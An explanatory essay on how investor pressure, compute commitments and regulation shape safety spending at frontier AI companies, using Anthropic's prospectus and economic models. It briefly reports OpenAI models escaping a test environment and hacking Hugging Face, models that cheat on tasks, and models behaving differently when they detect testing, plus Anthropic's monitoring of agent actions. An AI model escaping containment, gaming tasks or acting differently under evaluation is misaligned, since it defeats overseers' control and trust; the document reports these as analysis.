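# Investor pressure, regulatory demands and safety spending inside AI companies

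## Who pays for AI companies, who regulates them, and what counts as safety spending

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer expert questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. Building these models is expensive, and much of the money has come from investors who expect growth. The companies also work on keeping their models from causing harm, and governments have begun to require some of that work. Safety work uses money, researchers and computing power that could otherwise go into the next model, and its findings are sometimes a reason to delay a release. Whether commercial incentives systematically override this work is a factual question, and answering it requires knowing who funds the companies, who can make demands of them, and what counts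 as safety work.

### Where the money comes from

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case because in October 2026 it published a prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In the first half of 2025, its computing and infrastructure costs were $2.33 billion, about twice its revenue. In the first half of 2026, they were $8.95 billion, but revenue had grown faster, so they equaled 55% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

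Customers had begun to cover Anthropic's running costs, but the company still needed outside capital because it had to reserve much of its computing capacity years ahead, before it knew how much its customers would use. Under such a contract, called a compute commitment, the company often owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and at the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion in total and still had cash equal to 80% of that in June. Investors' money has so far helped Anthropic more by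 making its future commitments credible than by paying its past bills.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams draw on the profits of large advertising businesses, and xAI now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The independent companies have had to raise money from four kinds of funder, who do not all want the same thing.

Venture funds buy shares in private companies and make money by selling them later at a much higher price, usually after a takeover or a stock market listing. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites an August 2026 study that counted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in California that year, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. A fund that buys in when a company is already worth hundreds of billions of dollars profits only if the company becomes worth much more.

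Cloud and chip companies invest in their own customers. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside its listing. They gain if the shares rise, and many of them also profit when Anthropic buys computing power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal tally of what Anthropic must pay "regardless of actual usage": $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares, so any influence they have comes through contracts and future funding. Google also competes directly with Anthropic through Google DeepMind. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) describes the funding model as "deeply circular", with fierce competitors dependent on each other's survival.

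Lenders want their money back with interest, and they don't earn more if the company does very well. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so buyers see a real chance of default. Lenders have little reason to push for a risky leap in capability, but a long interruption of revenue would worry them as much as anyone.

Public shareholders can sell at any time and judge a company by its quarterly results. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* argues that this quarterly scrutiny has historically pushed technology firms to pursue growth above all else. Anthropic went public in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.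 Before the sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares for that reason.

### Who can make demands

A regulatory demand is a duty that a law or public authority imposes and can enforce by penalizing or restricting the company. Much of what AI companies do about safety falls outside that definition. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks set out which safeguards a model needs, depending on its capabilities. The report found that most such efforts remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into law.

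In the United States, both Congress and the states can pass AI laws. In June 2026, The Next Web described federal policy as stalled by a fight inside the White House over who should regulate. In Europe, the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. It can demand information from these companies and fine them, including those based elsewhere that sell in Europe.

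American state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, can sue AI companies under general consumer-protection law, even without an AI statute. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because its models had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment in July and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot's effects on users.

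California and Delaware also have authority over OpenAI, which is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware. In a 2025 letter, their attorneys general told the company that its "charitable mission" required safe deployment and that they would enforce it (Newsmax, *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths*, 2025). OpenAI was then negotiating with both offices over a restructuring.

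The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts nationally against unfair or deceptive business practices and harm to competition. Its power over deception bears indirectly on safety, because a company that advertises a safeguard and does not maintain it may have misled its customers, even if no law required the safeguard.

Public authorities do not always push AI companies towards caution. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* reports that Anthropic risked losing a large Pentagon contract early in 2026 in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous military use, and that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk in late February. California's move from budget deficit to surplus is partly due to the AI investment boom, so the state has a stake in the growth of the company it is suing.

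### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power a company uses to find, prevent or limit harm from its models. It takes six main forms.

- Alignment research looks for ways to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which nine Claude agents proposed and ran their own experiments on a safety problem. They closed 97% of the performance gap the task set, against 23% for two human researchers working for a week, and used about $18,000 of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.
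- Dangerous-capability testing checks what a model could help someone do. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues report.
- Monitoring watches models at work. Anthropic screens every action of the AI agents on its most-used internal platform before the action takes effect, and in August 2026 it blocked about one decision in 47,000, by the figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A second system reviews activity afterwards and sends about 50 cases a week to human staff.
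- Security keeps outsiders from stealing or tampering with models, and keeps models inside the environments meant to hold them. After the Hugging Face attack OpenAI promised "more isolated" environments for testing its agents.
- Misuse prevention stops customers from using a model to do harm. When a user of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, makes a sensitive cybersecurity request, a filter passes it to a less capable model.
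- Compliance paperwork shows an authority that the company has done what it must. A Delaware public benefit corporation, for instance, has to report on progress towards its stated mission at least once every two years, as CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* explains.

These categories overlap because a good deal of safety work also makes models easier to sell. A bank that uses a model to process loan applications wants it to follow the bank's rules every time and to stop when told. Safety researchers also want models to follow instructions reliably, since a model that ignores a small instruction today might ignore an order to shut down later. Bonta's complaint against OpenAI lists models that "fail to follow instructions" and "cheat on tasks" among the dangers to the public, and paying customers would call those product defects too. Anthropic's chief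 executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that businesses want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). The safety filter on Claude Fable 5 also protects Anthropic's business by catching attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers.

Amodei's argument holds for failures that customers notice. It is much weaker for a test that can only produce a reason to withhold a product, since no customer pays for that result. Any figure for safety spending therefore depends on how the company classifies work that serves both safety and capability. Anthropic classifies computing power as capability work when it advances both equally, according to the Reuters reporter Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A company that counted the same work as safety could report a larger figure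 without changing what it does.

### What a safety team needs

Safety teams need money and staff first, but they also need computing power for experiments on frontier models and authority over decisions, such as the right to delay a release until they have finished a test. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic acknowledged in a draft of its prospectus that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers.

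A safety team can have enough staff but too little computing power, because different people allocate them at different times. A manager can approve ten new safety posts this month, but the company contracted for this year's chips long ago and product teams want them too, so the new researchers may have to wait for computing time. The usual measure is the safety share of compute, which is the fraction of a stated amount of computing power that goes to safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes computing power among three things the company now reports. For one week in July 2026, it gave two safety shares, about 6% of the computing power for AI research and about 12% of the portion that AI directed. Both are correct, but they are shares of different totals, so neither can be interpreted without knowing its total.

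Authority can be missing even where the other resources are plentiful. A well-funded team may find a serious flaw, write it up, and watch managers release the model anyway. Formal authority can also exist without the other resources. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. This gives the board strong authority, but the board can act only on what staff with time and chips have discovered. Outside assessors can face similar limits. METR, an independent testing organisation, had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions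 freely, but readers could check little of the evidence for them.

### Override, and the pressures behind it

An override is a decision to cut, shorten or bypass, for commercial reasons, safety work that the company's own rules or safety staff called for. If a safety framework requires three weeks of testing and managers allow only one because a rival has announced a launch date, that is an override. It is not an override if the testers finish in a week because they have better tools. A company that never planned the test may be reckless, but it has not overridden anything. A company with minimal rules and a timid safety staff will therefore record few overrides, so a low count is weak evidence of good conduct.

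A systematic override is a pattern in which overrides recur across companies and years and become more likely as commercial pressure rises. Establishing this requires counting both the overrides and the occasions when safety work prevailed, such as Anthropic's delay in training a powerful model over security concerns, and checking whether the balance shifts as pressure increases. A list of bad episodes is not enough. Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This comes close to alleging systematic override at one company, but it is unproven. Proof would need to identify particular decisions and the safety work each one displaced, and include evidence of the motive.

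Investor pressure means any effect of funding terms, growth targets, valuations or share prices on what a company's managers decide. It is hard to tell when this pressure is the reason a company hurries, because other forces, including competition between companies, have the same effect. A company with no outside shareholders would still lose customers to a better rival, and Anthropic's draft prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to remain competitive. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic paper calling for a coordinated slowdown, warned of hard safety decisions under "competitive and geopolitical pressures" and did not mention shareholders in that passage. Competition and investor pressure also reinforce each other, as when a rival's release puts pressure on managers through the share price. SAN imagines OpenAI releasing a stronger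 chatbot, after which analysts call Anthropic too slow and shareholders complain on the next earnings call.

Founders may also want to move fast out of ambition or because they believe the technology will do great good. Looking at who controls the vote helps to distinguish this motive from investor pressure. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* describes as insulation from market forces. Public shareholders therefore cannot force the company to rush a model by voting, although they can sell their shares, and a falling price makes it more expensive to raise money. The founders can use this control to move quickly or to be cautious. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan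 Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The co-founders have enough votes to keep that promise, but other shareholders could not outvote them if they broke it.

Timing is a rough guide to whether investors, competition or a founder's own impatience is harming safety work. If investors are the cause, safety work should suffer most around funding rounds, listings and missed growth targets. If competition is the cause, the harm should follow rivals' launches, while harm from a founder's impatience should occur even without any of these events. Launches and funding rounds often fall in the same weeks, so a single case will rarely show which cause is responsible.

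Investors sometimes want what regulators want. Shareholder activists at Meta spent years trying to raise children's safety at the company's annual meetings, and management resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the same subject, so the protection these investors had asked for turned out to be in their financial interest too. Investors and regulators are at odds when a harm falls on outsiders and never leads to a fine, a lawsuit or a lost customer for the company. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else, and he wants AI companies to produce a second kind of prospectus covering those. A securities regulator can require the existing kind because its job is to protect the people who buy the shares.

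## Why a profit-seeking company may spend too little on safety

A company that treats safety purely as a business decision will keep spending on it until the next dollar saves the company less than a dollar. If outsiders suffer most of the harm from an accident, the company reaches that point early. This can happen without malice or carelessness, and a small model shows how large the shortfall in spending can be.

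### A worked example

Suppose a company is preparing to release a new AI model. Without safety work, the chance of a serious accident is 10%, and each $100 million of safety spending halves that chance. If s is safety spending in units of $100 million, the probability of an accident is 0.10 × 2^(−s). An accident causes $50 billion of harm, of which the company bears 10%, or $5 billion, through damages, fines and lost business. These numbers are illustrative because nobody knows the true ones. The example is meant to show how the answer changes when one of them changes.

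The first $100 million cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, which saves the company 5% of $5 billion, or $250 million. The second saves $125 million. The third would save only $62.5 million, so the company stops partway between the first and the third. To find exactly where, add its spending to its expected bill, with everything in units of $100 million:

s + 50 × 0.10 × 2^(−s)

This total is lowest where its derivative is zero, a requirement that economists call the first-order condition:

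1 = 50 × 0.10 × ln 2 × 2^(−s)

The left side is the cost of one more unit of safety, and the right side is the reduction in the expected bill. The solution is s = 1.79, so the company spends about $179 million and leaves a 2.9% risk.

If the company had to bear all $50 billion, the 50 in the equation would become 500, and it would spend about $512 million and leave a risk of 0.29%. The additional spending of about $330 million would prevent about $1.3 billion of expected harm. The company doesn't spend it because it would save only $130 million itself.

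Safety work can also delay a release. If each dollar spent on safety loses the company another dollar of revenue through delay, the left side of the condition becomes 2 and safety spending falls to about $79 million.

| The company's position | Safety spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bears 10% of the harm, and delay doubles the cost of safety | $79 million | 5.8% |
| Bears 10% of the harm | $179 million | 2.9% |
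| Bears all of the harm | $512 million | 0.29% |

With this formula, a company that pays for a tenth of the harm leaves ten times as much risk as one that pays for all of it. If an accident would cost the company less than about $1.4 billion, it spends nothing on safety, because even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar.

### Harm to third parties

The result comes from the 10% share. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and Bengio and colleagues list it among the market failures that make AI risks hard to manage. Their example is a system that lets someone create sexual images of a person without that person's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the cost of developing the product does not include.

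They add that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Each of these lowers the share of the damage that the company pays for. When a harm is spread over millions of people, few of them lose enough to sue. When it takes years to appear, the managers who made the decision may have left and the investors may have sold their shares. When nobody can trace it to a company, the victims have no one to sue.

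Harm from AI is especially hard to trace to whoever was at fault. One company trains the model, another builds an application on it, a third deploys the application, and a user types the request. An injured person would have to show which of them was at fault, often without access to the developer's records of how it managed the risk. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether existing liability law is adequate for such cases. They explain why companies are likely to spend too little on safety, but they do not estimate the size of the shortfall, which would depend partly on the fines that regulators impose in practice.

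### Harm larger than the company can pay

A court could in principle close the gap by making the company pay for all the harm it causes, but it cannot collect more than the company has. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. In his larger example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant even if it is not worth the risk, and may then run it with too little care.

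Shavell defines the efficient level of care as the one that minimises the cost of care plus the probability of an accident times the full harm. The worked example has the same form. An injurer that is indifferent to risk and cannot pay for the full harm makes the same calculation, but with the value of its own assets in place of the harm. So if the imaginary company's liability rose tenfold to the full $50 billion but it owned only $5 billion, it would still spend $179 million on safety.

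The size of the problem also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability an injurer pays for any accident it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than proper care. Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because proper care removes liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. In the worked example, only a company with $50 billion to lose would spend the full $512 million under strict liability, while about $18 billion would be enough under the negligence rule. A company with $5 billion would still choose to be negligent, since the risk of losing everything costs it less than proper care does. The negligence rule also requires a court to know what proper care is. That would be difficult for frontier models, since Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgment that a risk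 is acceptable.

Compulsory insurance is the obvious remedy, and it leads a company to take the right amount of care if the insurer can observe that care and adjust the premium accordingly. Otherwise, a fully insured company loses nothing when it causes harm, so it takes less care than an uninsured one. Shavell notes that insurers can easily check whether a utility has installed a safety device but may struggle to judge how well it trains its operators. Much AI safety work is closer to training operators, so insurers may struggle to judge it too.

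Shavell also considers minimum asset requirements, criminal penalties, direct regulation, and extending liability to parties, such as parent companies, that can control the injurer and have assets of their own. Regulation can force a company to take care, but a company that complies still doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it has too strong a reason to undertake the risky activity at all. For an AI company, that activity could be training the model.

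Later economists have qualified the argument. Friehe (2007) showed that under strict liability, risk-averse injurers may take more care when they cannot pay for the full harm than when they can. Van 't Veld and Hutchinson (2009), in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, point out that Shavell treats the cost of care as non-monetary, which is unrealistic for firms. Money a firm spends on care is no longer available to compensate victims, so spending and liability affect each other. Including this effect in the worked example lowers spending by only about $1 million. Shavell (2005) modelled individuals and expected many, though not all, of his conclusions to carry over to firms.

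Anthropic had more than $100 billion in cash and short-term investments in September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's figures, so a $50 billion judgment would not have exhausted them. Limited assets matter more for small developers, and for catastrophes so large that no company could pay for them.

### Races

In the worked example, delay cost a fixed one dollar for each dollar spent on safety. In a race, the cost of delay depends on what rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where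 e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than seeing a rival win. With n teams it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

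s = µ/(en)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero when µ is at least en. When µ and e both equal 1, the probability is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Every team would be better off if all chose full safety, but any one team could then gain by cutting safety slightly.

Halving the enmity between teams (e) removes the risk entirely for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. The risk also falls when skill matters more (a higher µ), because teams then gain less from skimping on safety. Less intuitively, the 50% risk for two teams rises to 67% if they know each other's capabilities, because the leader can see how close its rival is. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams gamble on low safety, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

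Armstrong and colleagues assume a race with a single finish line and a winner who takes everything. AI companies release new systems every few months, and a company that falls behind in spring can recover by autumn, so the pressure to gamble on any one release is weaker than in the model. They also assume that safety always slows development. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, questioned this and suggested that teams may have to be safe in some respects for their systems to work in the real world. The model is useful for identifying what makes a race dangerous, but because of these assumptions its percentages are not forecasts.

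Bengio and colleagues describe a milder version of the same pressure in the actual market, where a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Governments can face the same choice when they suspect other countries will not adopt comparable safety measures.

If everyone would prefer a slower race, the companies might agree to one. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists what they could do together, including testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and pausing when a model crosses a safety threshold. He examines how American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, could discourage such cooperation. A joint pause could look like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead argues that the possibility of an investigation may deter companies even if a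 court would eventually allow the pause. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what the law permits.

### Rewards for what is easy to measure

Externalities, limited assets and races would affect a company even if one person made all its decisions. But many people make those decisions, and they respond to what the company rewards. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them well.

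The employee has limited time and attention. With a bonus for the measurable task, the employee gives up bonus pay for every hour spent on the other task, and so shifts effort away from it. If the employer needs both tasks done, a strong bonus can do more harm than good. The best contract may then be a fixed salary, even though one task can be measured well and the employee would respond to a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why firms pay fixed wages more often than earlier theory predicted.

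An AI company can count revenue, users and benchmark scores every week, but it cannot count the accidents it has prevented. If a safety team at the imaginary company reduces the risk of an accident from 2.9% to 0.29%, the company will see no accident 99.7% of the time. Without the team's work, it would still have seen none 97% of the time, so a manager deciding on bonuses could hardly tell the difference. Even a company that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would spend too little on safety if it promoted the people who launched products on time, and its shareholders can lose as a result.

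Measuring safety directly has limits, because a team that earns its bonus from a safety benchmark will work on raising its score, which may not make the model safer. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so a dangerous model can score well. A company can do more by having people with no stake in the launch date judge whether a model is safe. The theory predicts what badly designed rewards would do, but it doesn't show whether AI companies actually pay their staff this way.

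### Safety in a supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives conditions under which competition, so far described only as a threat to safety, raises safety spending. In its model, one upstream provider trains a language model, and at least two downstream firms build it into competing products. The paper's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If a customer asks about cancelling a booking and the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers.

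The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, which Tsoy measures as the number of data points used in safety training. Each firm then bargains with it over the fee for using the model. Next, the firms decide how much safety training to add themselves, and finally they choose how much to sell. The firms bear all the costs of accidents, and the provider cares about safety only because a safer model earns higher fees. A firm's cost per unit of output is

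a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety data and k is the firm's own. The term a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, and b is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce. The exponent β determines how quickly those costs fall. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own.

Each firm turns out to have a target level of safety, and it tops up whatever the provider supplies until it reaches that level. The target is

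(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the firm's cost per data point and A is how much its profit falls when its costs rise.

Competition raises A. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole, so the firms would invest less if they could agree on the level that maximised their joint profit. How much less depends on the number of firms and on how similar their products are. In Tsoy's formulas, with β equal to 1 and products halfway between unrelated and identical, two firms each aim about 15% above the level that maximises joint profit, and ten firms each aim at twice that level.

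Adding competitors doesn't necessarily make products safer, because each new rival also reduces the profit that every firm has to protect. The target therefore falls as the number of firms grows, even while it remains above the industry's preferred level. That preferred level isn't the right one for society, since it leaves out harm to consumers that firms never pay for. When Tsoy adds that harm in an appendix, the best level of investment can rise or fall. More safety training prevents some accidents, but it also lowers costs, and cheaper products sell more. If training cannot prevent most of the harm, the extra sales may cause more harm than the training avoids.

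The provider, by contrast, recovers the value of its safety work only through fees, and the firms bargain to keep part of that value. With a flat subscription and equal bargaining power, the provider collects half of the value but pays the whole cost. Companies commonly price AI use per token, a small unit of text. Such fees weaken the provider's incentive further because they also discourage firms from using the model. But one round of safety training at the provider serves every firm, so with enough customers the provider may invest so much that the firms make no safety investment of their own.

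When the provider underinvests in safety, the firms might together be glad to pay it to do more, but each negotiates alone, so nobody makes that payment. If the firms still add their own safety work, the finished products end up equally safe whatever the provider does, but every firm repeats work the provider could have done once. If the provider is doing all the safety work, its underinvestment makes the products less safe.

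Tsoy then works out what a regulator could do.

- A minimum safety standard for the finished products has no effect if it is below the firms' own target. Above the target it raises safety, and the provider invests at least as much as before. The firms pay more, though, and if the standard is too strict they may stop using the model.
- An audit that requires a minimum from the provider never lowers total safety. Because the firms top up to a fixed target, a modest minimum mostly moves work from the firms to the provider, which saves money but doesn't make the products safer. A stricter minimum does make them safer, but it could drive the provider out of the market.
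- Higher fines for accidents raise b, and with it investment. They also reduce everyone's profits.
- Subsidies raise investment without reducing profits, but they cost public money. They have to go to whoever is doing the work at the margin, which means the firms if they are topping up and the provider if they are not.

Tsoy finds that making the provider liable for accidents does not always increase its investment in safety. If the law merely moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, investment doesn't change, because the provider charges higher fees to cover its new costs. If the law adds new liability, investment rises as long as training can prevent most of the accidents. If it cannot, the new liability mainly makes the whole business less profitable, and investment can fall.

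None of these interventions lowers safety spending in the basic model. Tsoy contrasts this with a 2025 paper by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, in which weak regulation of one provider and one firm can leave a product less safe than no regulation would. He attributes the difference to their model, which treats costs more simply and leaves out competition and bargaining. Legislators should therefore be wary of relying on either result.

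Tsoy's model has limited application to frontier AI companies because he excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows. He also assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly and that extra safety data never makes an AI model less useful. Adding more providers lowers the fees but leaves investment unchanged, which supports applying the result to a market with several AI companies. The analysis works best for the chatbot that gives bad advice. It has little bearing on an AI system that could help someone build a weapon, because the downstream firms would suffer too little of that harm to pay to prevent it.

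### When safety work improves the product

The worked example assumes that safety spending brings in no revenue, which is often wrong. If every safety dollar earned 50 cents in extra sales, it would in effect cost the imaginary company only 50 cents, and the company would spend about $279 million on safety instead of $179 million. At 90 cents it would spend $512 million, the same as a company that bore all the harm and earned nothing from safety. If every safety dollar earned back a dollar or more, the company would fund the work even if it ignored accidents.

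Whether this closes the gap depends on where the extra sales come from. If customers buy more because the product is worth more to them, society would also want more safety work, and the company would again leave ten times the ideal risk. If the sales come entirely from rivals, as some do in Tsoy's model, society gains nothing from the transfer and the ideal stays at $512 million. A company that earned 95 cents in this way would spend about $612 million. A company can therefore spend too much on safety, but only where customers can see how safe a product is and choose it for that reason. Felstead, who worries about a race to the bottom, accepts that companies may have some profit motive to build safe AI if the market demands it or they fear regulation.

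The company also needs to estimate the risk correctly. If it believed that the chance of an accident without safety work was 1% instead of 10%, it would spend nothing, since even the first $100 million would save it only $25 million. Optimism can therefore reduce safety spending as much as a bad incentive can, and competition gives a company a reason to be optimistic.

Finally, the worked example treats all safety spending alike. In practice, sales revenue pays for much of the safety work that customers notice. Work they never see, such as dangerous-capability testing, has to be justified by how much it reduces the company's own expected losses, so the argument for underspending applies to it fully. A company can therefore have a large safety budget and still do too little of the work that protects outsiders.

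## How funding terms, growth targets and share prices reach safety budgets

A real AI company decides how much to spend on safety after it has promised growth to investors and money to suppliers, whereas the imaginary company in the worked example could spend whatever it liked. Readers can use Anthropic's prospectus to trace those promises in dollars, from the share price to the chips available to safety researchers.

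### From a valuation to a release date

Anthropic's current revenue would justify only a small part of its valuation. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $965 billion in its last big private round, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. The November 2026 listing price implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, including staff options. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September was about $35 billion, according to thezvi.

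Suppose a buyer at that price wants a return of 10% a year for five years, and the market will by then value Anthropic at ten times its annual revenue. Revenue would have to reach about $240 billion, nearly seven times the figure for the year to September. No contract obliges Anthropic to reach that figure, but a long-term buyer at that price is counting on growth of roughly that size.

Growth on this scale needs chips, and Anthropic usually reserves computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The figures in The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* give a rough timetable for Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments.

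| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $69.8 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $378 billion | about $116 billion |
| After 2030 | about $448 billion | depends on the length of each contract |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to about $68 billion a year, slightly less than its spending commitments for the first twelve months. From late 2027, those commitments average about 70% more per year than that revenue, and Anthropic must also pay salaries. It expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips and over $20 billion with AMD. The total commitments exclude these deals because they fix no dollar amount.

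Anthropic's cash at the end of September and the proceeds of the listing would together cover the first year's commitments about three times over. The company is still under pressure to keep revenue growing, and that pressure increases from 2028.

Slowing down would not shrink Anthropic's computing bills, because it owes its big suppliers the money even if it abandons a lease, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX's AI unit alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, paid to the owner of xAI, a direct competitor. Anthropic has warned that its partners might fail to raise the money for chips, which could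 delay some bills. A delay would ease the payments but worsen the shortage of computing power.

New models bring in the revenue that pays for all this. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue, depends on new models (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). The third quarter offers some support for this, as growth slowed and thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to a strong release from OpenAI. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonal.

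Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters. At the same rate, it would take in $24.9 billion in the fourth quarter. If a month of extra testing delayed the next model and pushed all of that growth back by a month, it would take in $21.9 billion, or $3 billion less, with the same computing bill. This surely exaggerates the loss, because existing models go on attracting customers. But even a tenth of it, $300 million, is more than the imaginary company's entire safety budget of $179 million.

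Anthropic has also told investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company calls frequent releases inherent to staying at the frontier and warns that it may lack time to test them. Under those conditions, pressure to release could override safety testing, though Anthropic hasn't admitted that this has happened. Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, partly because shareholders may sue over a risk they were not told about. The warning is good evidence that the pressure exists, but it reveals little about how managers respond.

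### Competition for chips and engineers

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but lost $567 million in the third, even though revenue had risen by almost half. The main reason was that customers wanted more computing power than Anthropic had reserved, so it bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones.

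The quarter's loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without it, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion. Adjusted operating income, which leaves out some such items, rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. It fell from 19% to 15% of revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Anthropic expects to use still more short-term capacity soon.

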